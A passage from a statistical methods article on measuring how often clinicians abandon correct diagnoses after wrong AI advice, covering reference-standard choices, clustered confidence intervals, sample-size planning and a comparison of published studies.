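These figures are very rough. The 49% comes from five people reading eight X-rays and has a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 81%. The direction of the AI's error is also confounded with difficulty, because the false-alarm X-rays were much harder to read without AI. An earlier mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, cited by Bernstein and colleagues, suggests that difficulty matters a great deal. When computer-aided detection missed a cancer, 21% of readers who used it reported the cancer, as did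 46% of a separate group without it. The software therefore overturned at least 54% of correct judgements, well above the 31% to 34% for missed cancers in the table.

With a real fetal ultrasound AI, readers seemed to follow the two kinds of error at more similar rates. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that readers followed 70% of the AI's missed abnormalities and 76% of its false alarms, though some of the paper's percentages don't add up. These figures include readers who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

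A study should therefore report θ separately for missed disease and false alarms. A combined figure depends on the mix of errors, and the two types have different consequences for patients.

### Hard cases and lucky guesses

A clinician may reach the right answer by guessing. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and clinicians either know the right one or guess. Suppose also that clinicians who know the answer never follow wrong advice, while those who guess always do.

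| Per 100 readings with wrong advice | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician knows the answer | 90 | 20 |
| Clinician guesses correctly | 5 | 40 |
| Clinician guesses wrongly | 5 | 40 |
| θ | 5 of 95 = 5% | 40 of 60 = 67% |

The clinicians treat advice the same way in both columns, but θ is about thirteen times higher on the hard cases. Two hospitals or two groups of doctors can be compared on θ only if they read cases of similar difficulty.

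Real clinicians do not divide so neatly into those who know and those who guess. In the lung study, pathologists whose unaided answer was right were still right four weeks later in 22 of 34 readings, despite the wrong advice. Those whose unaided answer was wrong were right in only 4 of 86. If the correct unaided answers had been pure luck, the two groups should have done about equally well the second time. Some of the gap may arise because the first group included better pathologists and easier cases, but many in that group presumably had good reasons for their answer.

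Asking clinicians how confident they are when they give their first answer lets the researcher report θ separately for confident and unconfident answers. A high θ for confident answers is more worrying, because clinicians are giving up judgements they had reason to trust.

Difficulty should be measured with clinicians who are not in the study. Guo and colleagues had no independent ratings, so they defined a case as hard if many of the eight pathologists got it wrong without AI. On the hardest third, accuracy rose from 60% without AI to 80% with it. Some of that rise would have happened without AI, because a few careless slips can put a case in the hardest third, and the same pathologists would not repeat them. The same problem would distort a comparison of θ between easy and hard cases.

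Another option is to measure how much experts disagree about a case. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports results for skin cases assessed by a panel of three dermatologists. In one of the two datasets, when the panel was unanimous, other dermatologists included the right diagnosis in their top three 92% of the time and the AI did so 82% of the time. When all three panel members disagreed, both figures were about 62%. Mistakes in the reference standard could explain part of this fall, since a panel that cannot agree is more likely to settle on a wrong answer.

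### What happens when the reference standard is wrong

Changing the reference standard can turn a harmful switch into a beneficial one. Suppose a doctor calls an X-ray normal, sees that the AI calls it abnormal and changes the answer to abnormal. The switch is harmful if the reference standard is "normal" but beneficial if it is "abnormal", in which case the reading no longer belongs in the denominator of θ.

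Even laboratory tests can leave the correct diagnosis in doubt. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that in dermatology, specialists agree only moderately when they examine tissue under a microscope, although researchers treat this examination as the gold standard. Studies usually reduce the experts' opinions to one "true" label, often by majority vote.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, by Márton Baltay and colleagues, demonstrates this scoring problem most clearly. The participants were 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training, so their rates should not be applied to clinicians, but the same problem could arise in a study of doctors.

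Each student judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. In the session with AI, they recorded a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The X-rays came from a public repository that labelled half of them as diseased. Against those labels, the AI was wrong on 15 of the 50. The researchers had sampled the images to produce this error rate, and had trained the AI on other images from the same repository.

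One radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the X-rays again on a five-point scale, without seeing the old labels, the AI's answers or the students' answers. After discussion, they placed 23 of the 50 in the grade between healthy and diseased, which the researchers treated as indeterminate. Of the 25 images that the repository labelled healthy, the panel found 14 indeterminate and five diseased. Of the 25 labelled diseased, it found nine indeterminate and none healthy. The main analysis used the 27 images that the panel classified as healthy or diseased.

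The table separates the effect of dropping the indeterminate images from the effect of changing the labels. The over-reliance counts and θ values are calculated from the published results.

| | Repository labels, 50 images | Repository labels, 27 images | Panel labels, 27 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings with AI | 2,550 | 1,377 | 1,377 |
| Readings with wrong advice | 765 | 357 | 306 |
| Over-reliance | 398 (15.6%) | 157 (11.4%) | 107 (7.8%) |
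| Right-to-wrong changes | 59 | 33 | 40 |
| Approximate maximum θ | 14% | 14% | 17% |

Over-reliance here means agreeing with a wrong AI, whatever the student's first answer was. Dropping the indeterminate images reduced it from 15.6% to 11.4% of readings, and relabelling reduced it further to 7.8%. The second fall came entirely from the five images that the panel moved from healthy to diseased. The AI had classified three of them as diseased, so 101 readings in which students agreed with it no longer counted as over-reliance. It had classified the other two as healthy, so 51 readings previously counted as correct agreement became over-reliance.

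Right-to-wrong changes followed a different pattern, falling from 59 to 33 when the researchers dropped the indeterminate images, then rising to 40 after relabelling. The students changed their answers 101 times on the 27 images under either standard, but relabelling reclassified a net seven of those changes from improvements to mistakes.

The last row of the table assumes that every right-to-wrong change followed wrong advice, and that no student corrected a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Under these assumptions, θ rose slightly while over-reliance halved. The true θ is lower if the first assumption is false and higher if the second is false.

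The two measures can diverge because most over-reliance in this study occurred in readings where the student was already wrong before seeing the AI. Under the repository labels, students ended up agreeing with the wrong AI about 398 times, but they gave up a correct first answer in at most 59 of these readings. Treating the 15.6% as the rate at which students abandoned correct answers for the AI's wrong ones would therefore overstate that rate at least sixfold.

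How the indeterminate images are classified matters even more. Counting them all as healthy gives 354 cases of over-reliance, of which 247 were false alarms. Counting them all as diseased gives 533 cases, all of them missed diseases, even though the students' answers were the same. A reader who saw only one of these analyses could draw the wrong conclusion about which errors people tend to accept.

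The reference standard also affected how useful the AI seemed. Under the repository labels, students were right 60.4% of the time without the AI and 65.3% with it. Most of the improvement came from the indeterminate images, where seeing the AI's answer led to 116 changes from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong. But on those images, "right" meant agreeing with the repository that had supplied the AI's training labels. On the other 27 images, scored by the panel, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance.

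Baltay and colleagues conclude only that their results changed between two expert standards, and they don't claim that either the panel or the repository was right. The panel's members agreed poorly with one another before discussion. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement, was 0.18 on the five-point scale and 0.38 for healthy versus diseased. The panel also gave higher grades on average than the repository, so its members may just have been more inclined to see disease. They sometimes gave different final grades to images with identical sets of individual ratings.

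### Setting and reporting the standard

The experts who set the reference standard should not see the AI's answer. If they do, a persuasive wrong answer may sway them too, and the study will then score the AI as right. This removes the readings in which clinicians were most likely to abandon a correct judgement. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, two senior radiologists set the standard without access to the AI's output or the first readers' reports. They looked at the AI's output afterwards, but only to explore its errors.

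*Accuracy of DentalMonitoring's artificial intelligence* describes a riskier procedure. When the AI disagreed with a panel of experts, an outside expert saw both answers and made the final decision. Nobody reviewed the cases in which the AI and the panel agreed, so the review could correct the panel when the AI was right but would miss any mistake they shared. If there is only time to give some cases a second review, the researcher should include a random sample of those in which the AI and the panel agreed.

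Studies should report results for doubtful cases separately. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* excluded scans that the experts could not diagnose confidently. That is reasonable for measuring a model's accuracy, but clinicians still have to deal with such scans and may be especially open to advice about them. A study can't estimate θ for these cases because they have no agreed right answer to abandon, but it can report how often clinicians changed their answer to match the AI's.

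The experts' individual ratings are worth keeping. The study of oral lesions asked its panel for a single unanimous answer and did not retain the separate opinions, so nobody can calculate how well the experts agreed. With the ratings, a researcher can also estimate θ without forcing each case into one category. For cases with two possible answers, take every reading in which the clinician first disagreed with the AI, and weight it by the share of experts who support the clinician's answer:

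weighted θ = sum of weights for readings that switched ÷ sum of weights for all these readings

Suppose clinicians disagree with the AI in 50 readings of each of two X-rays. On the first X-ray, all five experts support the clinicians, who switch to the AI's answer in ten readings. On the second, three of the five experts support the clinicians, who switch in 25. The weighted θ is (10 + 0.6 × 25) ÷ (50 + 0.6 × 50), or 31%. A majority vote would treat the clinicians as fully right on both X-rays and give 35%. The weighted figure can still be wrong, because all five experts may share the same misconception.

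If more than one reference standard is defensible, the researcher should specify them all before seeing the results and report θ under each, with the numbers of at-risk readings and harmful switches. The report should also show how the results change when the cases stay the same and only the labels change, as in the last two columns of the knee X-ray table. If θ is 15% under one standard and 40% under another, the researcher needs better evidence about the patients, such as a biopsy or a later scan, to settle which is right, because recruiting more clinicians will not resolve the difference.

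## Computing the estimate and its uncertainty

After scoring every answer against the reference standard, a researcher calculates θ by dividing the number of at-risk readings that ended in the AI's wrong answer by the total number of at-risk readings.

Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, asked 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians in China to sort cases into seven categories, mostly causes of hoarseness, from voice recordings and basic patient information. One to two weeks later, each clinician saw the same 25 cases again, along with their own first answer and a card showing an AI's answer. The published totals and percentages imply these counts for the 800 readings:

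| Clinician's answers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 281 | 74 |
| Right, then wrong | 15 | 28 |
| Wrong, then right | 94 | 5 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 146 | 157 |

The AI was wrong in 264 readings, and the clinician was initially right in 102 of them. In 24 of the 102, the clinician switched to the AI's category, so θ is 23.5%. In another four, the clinician switched to a different wrong category, which makes the right-to-wrong rate 27%.

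### Pooling readings or averaging clinicians

The 23.5% is a pooled proportion. Every at-risk reading counts equally, so clinicians with more at-risk readings have more influence on the estimate. The alternative is to calculate a rate for each clinician and average the rates.

Suppose one clinician switches in one of ten at-risk readings and another switches in one of two. The pooled proportion is 2 of 12, or 17%, but the average of the two clinicians' proportions, 10% and 50%, is 30%. The two figures differ when the number of at-risk readings a clinician has is related to how easily they switch. This is likely, because clinicians who are often right have more correct judgements to abandon and are presumably harder to sway, which would make the pooled figure the lower one.

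The pooled proportion describes the correct judgements in the study, while the average of the clinicians' individual rates describes a clinician picked at random. The average is useful only if each clinician has a fair number of at-risk readings. Goddard's GPs had about three each, so a typical GP's rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A clinician with no at-risk readings has no rate and is left out of the average.

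### Why the simple interval is too narrow

The Wilson interval is a good starting point for a proportion from a small sample. If p is the observed proportion, n the number of at-risk readings and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the estimated 27 of 79 readings in Goddard's study, this gives a range of about 25% to 45%. The calculation treats 79 as an exact count of independent readings, but the count is approximate and the readings are not independent. A GP who trusts the program may follow it repeatedly, and several GPs may be swayed by the same tempting wrong recommendation.

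All 27 right-to-wrong changes came from 15 of the 26 GPs. This is weaker evidence of clustering than it seems, because each GP saw only six pieces of wrong advice. Even if all the GPs had been equally easy to sway, about eight would have made no such change by chance, compared with the 11 who actually made none. Goddard warned that the pooled figures ignore how results vary by participant, and ran the main significance tests on 26 GPs instead of 520 readings.

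The design effect measures how much clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of readings by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent readings that would be equally informative. A formula for the variance from Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, leads to

design effect = 1 + (a − 1)ρ₁ + (b − 1)ρ₂

Here ρ₁ is the share of the variation in switching that comes from differences between clinicians, and ρ₂ is the share from differences between cases. For the average at-risk reading, a is the number of at-risk readings by the same clinician and b is the number on the same case, both including the reading itself. We find a by squaring each clinician's number of at-risk readings, adding up the squares and dividing by the total number of at-risk readings. For the two clinicians above, a is (100 + 4) ÷ 12, or 8.7, although they average six at-risk readings each.

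In Goddard's study, a was probably about 3.5 and b about 5. If both values of ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 0.25 + 0.4 = 1.65. The 79 readings would be equivalent to about 48 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 22% to 48%. If both values were 0.2, the interval would be 21% to 51%. These values of ρ are only illustrations, because the published counts are too coarse to estimate ρ from.

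### Resampling clinicians and cases

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the study's own data. Drawing individual readings would ignore the clustering, so Owen's version draws whole clinicians and whole cases:

1. Draw clinicians at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the study.
2. Separately, do the same with the cases.
3. Keep every at-risk reading in which a drawn clinician read a drawn case, counting it again for each repeat, and calculate θ.
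4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

This method needs no model of how clinicians switch, but it assumes that the clinicians and cases resemble random samples from the populations of interest. It also overestimates the variance, by about twice the variance that a bootstrap of individual readings would give. This excess hardly matters for the film ratings Owen analysed, where each rating shared its film with about 56,000 others on average, but it matters a lot when each clinician has only three at-risk readings. In the Goddard example with ρ at 0.1, the variance would be about 2.2 times as large as it should be, and the interval about 1.5 times as wide. Owen suggests running both bootstraps and subtracting twice the variance given by the bootstrap of individual readings, although the result can be negative.

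Hou and colleagues resampled both clinicians and patients to get an interval for the overall gain in accuracy, which was 7.0 percentage points (1.7 to 13.5). If the 800 readings had been independent, the interval would have been about 4.1 to 9.9, half as wide. The bootstrap variance was therefore about four times the variance calculated assuming independence, and Owen's subtraction would reduce it to about twice that variance.

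A bootstrap needs a reasonable number of switches. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) puts the chance that a given participant-item pair appears in a resample at about 40%. A typical resample of Hou's data would contain about ten of the 24 harmful switches. In a study with five switches, a typical resample would contain about two, and the interval would be erratic.

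### Models for clustered readings

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) estimate the average rate and use the differences between clinicians to calculate its standard error. If the researcher weights all readings equally, the estimate is the pooled proportion. A common alternative is to assume that any two readings by the same clinician are equally correlated, which moves the estimate towards the average of the clinicians' rates.

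GEE normally assume that different clinicians' readings are independent, which is doubtful when everyone reads the same cases. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* used GEE with readings grouped by participant and lists the lack of an analysis with both participant and case effects as a limitation.

The usual GEE standard error is also too small when there are few clinicians. *Missing binary outcomes under covariate‐dependent missingness in cluster randomised trials* cites a recommendation of at least 40 clusters, which here would mean 40 clinicians. Goddard had 26 and Hou had 32. In simulations for *Estimating relative risks in multicenter studies with a small number of centers*, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% to 87% of the time with four centres. Kauermann and Carroll's correction largely solved the problem. Thompson, Hemming and colleagues (2020)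 compared it with several others in *Comparison of small-sample standard-error corrections for generalised estimating equations*. *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* reports that they recommend it as one option when there are fewer than 50 clusters. The free R package *geessbin* includes 11 adjusted versions of the standard error.

Mixed models can allow for clinicians and cases together. For clinician i and case j, the model is

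log-odds of a harmful switch = β + uᵢ + vⱼ

where u is higher for clinicians who switch easily and v is higher for cases with tempting wrong advice. The model assumes that both vary according to a normal distribution. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) takes this approach to cases where the AI was wrong, with separate effects for participants, patients and labels.

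Converting β into a probability gives the rate for a typical clinician on a typical case, not θ. That rate is usually further from 50% than the average over all clinicians and cases. If β is −1.2 and u and v each have a standard deviation of 1, the typical rate is 23% but the average is about 28%. The researcher has to average the model's predictions to get a figure comparable with the pooled proportion.

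With few at-risk readings per clinician, the estimated variation between clinicians may be zero simply because the data contain too little information about it. If one group has no switches, the estimated difference in log-odds between groups is infinite, so the comparison can fail. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses likelihood-ratio tests partly because they work better when rates are close to 0% or 100%. Modified versions of GEE can also produce an estimate in such cases, but *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* found that their intervals were often still too narrow.

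A statistical model cannot make up for too few readings. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations where they saw it, and in 19 of 47 where the software hid it. In the mixed model, the odds of giving that diagnosis were 2.08 times as high when doctors saw it, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 5.19. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a small reduction in the odds to a fivefold increase.

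For a study with around a hundred at-risk readings, the two-way bootstrap with Owen's subtraction is probably the best main analysis. It keeps the pooled proportion and accounts for both kinds of clustering. A mixed model becomes more attractive with several hundred at-risk readings, especially if the researcher wants to know why some clinicians or cases have a higher θ.

### What a McNemar test measures

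Many studies use a McNemar test to compare the number of right-to-wrong changes (b) with the number of wrong-to-right changes (c). The usual statistic, (b − c)² ÷ (b + c), tests whether accuracy changed overall. It can't estimate θ because it includes neither the number of at-risk readings nor the AI's error rate.

The table shows what would happen to Goddard's GPs if the program's error rate were different but they still took good and bad advice as readily as they seem to have done.

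| Program wrong | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | McNemar result | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 87 | Strong net benefit | 34% |
| 30% (actual) | 27 | 68 | Strong net benefit | 34% |
| 50% | 45 | 49 | No clear difference | 34% |

θ can therefore be high even when the McNemar result is strongly positive. Judged by the repository labels, the students in *Ground Truth Bias* made 184 changes from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong (p < 0.001), so the AI helped them on balance by those labels. The ordinary test also treats readings as independent, so its p-value is too small if they cluster.

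### How many readings a study needs

To estimate θ to within a margin d, a study needs about z²θ(1 − θ)/d² independent at-risk readings. For a margin of five percentage points around 30%, that is 3.84 × 0.21 ÷ 0.0025, or 323. Dividing that number by the expected share of at-risk readings gives the total number of readings needed. If the AI is wrong in 30% of readings and clinicians working without it are right in 80% of those, 24% of all readings are at risk and the study needs about 1,350 in total.

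The number grows quickly as the AI improves. The 45% in the table is the endoscopists' unaided accuracy on the videos that a real AI got wrong.

| AI wrong | Clinician right in those readings | Readings needed if independent | With a design effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 1,350 | 4,000 |
| 30% | 45% | 2,400 | 7,200 |
| 5% | 80% | 8,100 | 24,200 |
| 5% | 45% | 14,400 | 43,100 |

The design effect depends on how the researcher allocates the cases. Suppose 30 clinicians all read the same 20 cases with wrong advice and initially judge 80% of them correctly. This gives 480 at-risk readings, 16 per clinician and 24 per case. If the readings were independent, the margin would be about four points, but if both values of ρ are 0.1, the design effect is 4.8 and the margin is nine points. Spreading the same number of readings over 100 cases, so that each clinician reads a different selection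 of 20, lowers the design effect to 2.9 and the margin to seven points. With only 20 cases, recruiting more clinicians could not bring the margin below about six points, because the uncertainty about the cases would remain.

Few researchers choose a sample size with the precision of this estimate in mind. Hou and colleagues made no formal sample-size calculation. Goddard's target of 72 GPs came from a formula for comparing how often two groups follow bad advice. With three at-risk readings each, 72 GPs would have given a margin of error of about six percentage points before allowing for clustering.

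### Zero switches, dropouts and lucky answers

If a study finds no harmful switches, the ordinary bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero, because no resample can contain a switch. The "rule of three" is a better guide. With no switches in n independent at-risk readings, it puts the 95% upper limit for θ at about 3/n, which is about 10% for 30 readings. If the design effect is 2, 30 readings carry only as much information as 15 independent ones, and the limit is about 20%. The researcher has to take the design effect from a similar study, since it's impossible to estimate how switches cluster from data without any.

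Dropouts need to be handled separately when estimating θ. If a clinician records a correct first answer, receives wrong advice and leaves before giving a final answer, the reading is at risk but its outcome is missing. Suppose clinicians switched in 30 of 100 complete at-risk readings, and ten more at-risk readings lack a final answer. Then θ for all 110 lies between 27%, if none of those ten would have ended in a switch, and 36%, if all of them would have.

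Some people who drop out still provide complete at-risk readings. Ten of the students missing from the analysis in *Ground Truth Bias* attended the session with AI but skipped the later one without it. The AI session recorded answers both before and after the advice, so their readings could have counted towards θ even though they couldn't be used to compare the two sessions.

The filter for at-risk readings also selects answers that were right by luck, which can distort comparisons between groups. For example, trainees might be right 60% of the time and specialists 95%, with each viewing independent of the last. Even if the AI had no influence, 40% of the trainees' correct answers would then be wrong on a second viewing, compared with 5% of the specialists'. In a study of two-answer cases, researchers could mistake this for a large difference in θ. They can correct for it using a group that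 rereads cases without AI, calculating the correction separately for trainees and specialists.

The clinicians in Hou's study saw their own first answer during the second round, which should have reduced such accidental changes. They changed 5.1% of the correct answers that the AI agreed with. The rate without advice could well be higher, because agreement from the AI discourages clinicians from reconsidering. Hou and colleagues call for a randomised study that includes a second review without AI.

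### What a paper should report

A paper that estimates θ should include:

- the counts for all eight combinations of unaided judgement, AI recommendation and final judgement, plus the number of switches to the AI's own answer if there are more than two possible answers
- θ as a fraction as well as a percentage, with an interval that allows for clustering by clinician and by case
- how many clinicians and cases supplied the at-risk readings, and how unevenly
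- the planned number of at-risk readings and the reasoning behind it
- how many clinicians dropped out and how many at-risk readings lack a final answer
- how often correct answers changed without advice, if the study measured it

Roser and colleagues meet the first requirement, but they give no interval for their rate of apparent harmful switches.

Existing guidelines cover only part of this list. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum that studies of an AI's diagnostic accuracy should report, including missing data, the intended sample size and the precision of the estimates. It also includes a table of the AI's results against the reference standard, but that table shows only how often the AI was wrong. Adding the clinician's first and final answers would give sixteen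 counts for a two-answer diagnosis, enough to calculate θ separately for missed disease and false alarms. Researchers may not follow a guideline, either. In a completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the space beside the intended sample size is blank.

Guidelines for early clinical use of AI come closer, since they call for reporting how often users agreed with the system and when they changed their minds, but a paper could comply without giving the denominator of θ. Another opportunity is *Evaluation of AI-assisted medical image interpretation*, a project to agree a core set of outcomes for studies in which several clinicians interpret the same images. The eight counts would be easy to add to that set, because any study that records answers with and without AI already has the data.

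## What published studies report, and what moves the rate

Few researchers have published enough counts to calculate θ, so readers usually find a different rate. The best-known figure is 6% to 11%, from the literature review in Goddard's thesis. Goddard screened almost 14,000 papers, kept 74 and found only four comparable clinical studies that had counted "negative consultations". Two tested diagnostic programs, and the other two tested sources where clinicians looked up answers.

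### The history behind 6% to 11%

The oldest of the four rates, 6%, comes from *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999), in which 216 doctors and final-year medical students each worked through nine difficult cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses, consulted one of two programs and wrote a second list. The researchers lost one person's data, which left 1,935 pairs of lists. The right diagnosis was on the first list in 764 of them. After the consultation, participants dropped it from 117 lists, or 6% of the 1,935, and added it to 232 others.

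Those 117 losses are 6.0% of all readings but 15% of the 764 in which the participant started out right. The rate among at-risk readings was probably higher, because the program must have supported the right diagnosis in some of the 764. If its output left out the right diagnosis in half of them, and all 117 losses were in that half, the rate would be 31%.

Even that rate would only approximate θ, because a doctor can drop the right diagnosis from a list without adopting anything the program suggested. Participants also typed in the patient's findings themselves, so two doctors with the same case could receive different advice.

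Goddard's review gives the other three rates. In Berner's 2003 study of a diagnostic program, 21 of 272 answers (8%) went from right to wrong, where the 272 includes answers that were wrong to begin with. Westbrook (2005) and McKibbon (2006) found rates of 7% and 11% among clinicians who answered questions using electronic information sources. θ isn't defined for these two studies because the clinicians searched for themselves, so there was no single recommendation that could be right or wrong.

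Westbrook's clinicians were right only 29% of the time before they searched, and they lost about 24% of those correct answers. Clinicians in the study by Friedman and colleagues lost 15% of theirs. The rates look almost identical, at 7% for Westbrook and 6% for Friedman, only when they are calculated over all readings, including those where the clinician's first answer was wrong.

Goddard's review also reports that wrong advice raises the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. This is a relative risk and should not be quoted as θ. It comes from four different studies, three on computer-read electrocardiograms and one on nurses checking drug orders. Participants made the error in 231 of 427 readings with wrong advice (54%) and in 172 of 407 without advice (42%). If we simply add the studies together and apply the bounds for parallel groups, wrong advice overturned between 21% and 94% of correct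 judgements.

### Recent studies with a first answer

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, October 2026) gives nearly the full set of counts. Three professors and ten residents (doctors in specialist training) sorted 100 images of the eardrum into three categories, then sorted them again three months later with an AI's answers beside them. The AI was wrong on five images, so the 13 doctors made 65 readings with wrong advice.

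A correct diagnosis became incorrect in 46 of the 1,300 pairs of readings (3.5%). Only 13 of these changes came after wrong advice from the AI. In the other 33, the AI had agreed with the doctor's correct first answer, and Yi and colleagues reasonably attribute these changes to inconsistency over the three months.

The paper's other figures give a range for the number of at-risk readings. In 33 readings, doctors who had first disagreed with the AI rejected its wrong answer and ended up right. In at most five of these, the doctor had started out wrong, so in 28 to 33 the doctor kept a correct answer. Adding the 13 readings in which the doctor gave up a correct answer makes 41 to 46 at-risk readings, of which 28% to 32% ended wrong. θ may be a little lower, because in some of the 13 the doctor could have switched to the third category instead of the AI's.

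Other researchers have published only the net change in accuracy. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant received three examinations from a set of 21, nine of which the AI got wrong. Participants judged each image unaided, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally judged the whole examination after seeing the AI's verdict. When the AI was wrong, average accuracy fell from 62% to 58%.

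That small fall could be the net result of many changes in both directions. Also, the first answer is about a single image, while the last is about the whole examination. A fracture may show in one view but not another, so "no fracture" can be a sensible answer for the image and still count as wrong for the examination.

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) describes a pilot study in which 50 GPs diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29. At least 24% of initially correct diagnoses therefore became wrong, even if every GP was right at first. If the GPs started at 74%, their accuracy on everyday cases, the minimum is about a third.

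There is less evidence on language models. The chatbot trial by Everett and colleagues recorded first answers, but its scores covered more than the diagnosis. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a Columbia University experiment in which a language model explained diagnoses made by a separate image-recognition model. Half of the 153 primary care doctors answered before seeing the AI, but they were rarely right on their own, so there were few correct answers for them to abandon.

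Here are the studies of clinicians side by side. "Right answers lost" counts only changes after wrong advice where the data allow it.

| Study | Task | Participants | AI wrong | Right answers lost | How the paper reports it | θ, or why it can't be calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard | Prescribing | 26 GPs | 30% | 27 | 5.2% of all readings | About 34% |
| Roser and colleagues | Gullet videos | 22 endoscopists | 15% | 20 | Eight counts; the abstract's 9% concerns right advice | 29% |
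| Guo and colleagues | Lung pathology | 8 pathologists | 2% | 12 | Change in accuracy | 35% |
| Hou and colleagues | Voice recordings | 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians | 33% | 24 | Change in accuracy | 24% |
| Yi and colleagues | Eardrum images | 13 professors and residents | 5% | 13 | 3.5% of all readings, from 46 changes | At most 28% to 32% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Tumour-cell percentage | 28, mostly pathologists | Probably up to half of images | 38 | 7% of all readings | At least 14% if the AI was wrong on ten images or fewer |
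| *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* | Skin lesions | 50 GPs | One group of cases | Net fall of 24 points | Change in accuracy | Right-to-wrong rate at least 24% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 5 radiologists | 13% | Net fall of 30 to 35 points | Change in accuracy | 31% to 34% for missed cancers, 71% to 100% for false alarms |
| Friedman and colleagues | Difficult diagnoses | 215 doctors and students | Not in the totals | 117 | 6.0% of all readings | No count of wrong advice |
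| Berner | Diagnosis | Clinicians | Not in the totals | 21 | 8% of all readings | No count of wrong advice |
| Westbrook | Clinical questions | Clinicians | No single recommendation | 7% of readings | 7% of all readings | Not defined |
| McKibbon | Clinical questions | Physicians | No single recommendation | 11% of readings | 11% of all readings | Not defined |
| Rainey and colleagues | Arm and hand X-rays | 94 radiographers and students | 43% | Net fall of 5 points | Change in accuracy | Net changes only |
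| Everett and colleagues | Written cases | 43 doctors who answered first | Not separated | 12 scores fell | 8% of all cases | Score covers more than the diagnosis |
| Xu and colleagues | Skin conditions | 153 primary care doctors | About 21% | No clear net fall | Change in accuracy | Very few correct first answers |

The first five rows are the most informative. Changes after wrong advice made up 5.2% of all readings in Goddard's study and 0.2% in Guo's. Among at-risk readings, however, the rates range only from 24% to 35%. So most of the variation in the usual figures comes from how often the AI was wrong and how often clinicians were right before seeing its advice.

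The five studies probably agree more closely than their sample sizes justify, since none has more than about 100 at-risk readings. Even if we treat readings as independent, the 95% interval is 16% to 33% for Hou's clinicians and 22% to 52% for Guo's pathologists. The rates also don't account for correct answers that would have changed without the AI. The false alarms in Bernstein's experiment show that θ can be far higher than a third.

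*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 doctors and nurses who looked for skin damage from moisture in images of wounds. Accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, but the study adds no evidence about θ. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit of right advice as a tenfold increase in the probability of a correct decision. A probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less, so the figure is presumably an odds ratio. If so, a clinician who is right 60% of the time alone would be right 94% of the time with correct advice.

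### Experience

Findings differ on whether experience protects clinicians from wrong advice. Goddard's review cites several studies in which experienced doctors relied less on advice or were better at spotting errors, but also one in which older participants made more errors with a medication system. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were the least accurate when the suggestion was wrong. In the ear study, the professors changed right answers to wrong ones most often, in 5.0% of readings, compared with 4.0% for junior residents and 2.2% for senior residents.

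The result of the ear study reverses when the denominator changes. The calculation that gives 41 to 46 at-risk readings overall also works separately for professors and residents.

| | Professors | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| All right-to-wrong changes, out of all readings | 15 of 300 = 5.0% | 31 of 1,000 = 3.1% |
| Right-to-wrong changes after wrong advice, out of at-risk readings | 1 of 12 or 2 of 13 = 8% to 15% | 11 or 12 of 28 to 34 = 33% to 41% |

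The professors abandoned 15 correct diagnoses, and in 13 or 14 of those cases the AI had agreed with them. Yi and colleagues suggest that the professors' extra false alarms may show that AI can sway even experts, but that explanation doesn't fit most of these changes, which went against the AI's advice. The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance, because it comes from only three professors and five wrong recommendations.

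The radiography study had a similar result. After seeing the AI's advice, students said they had changed their minds 33% of the time and qualified radiographers 19%. The difference doesn't seem to come from students disagreeing with the AI more often. Based on their accuracy before the advice, both groups should have disagreed with it about 57% of the time.

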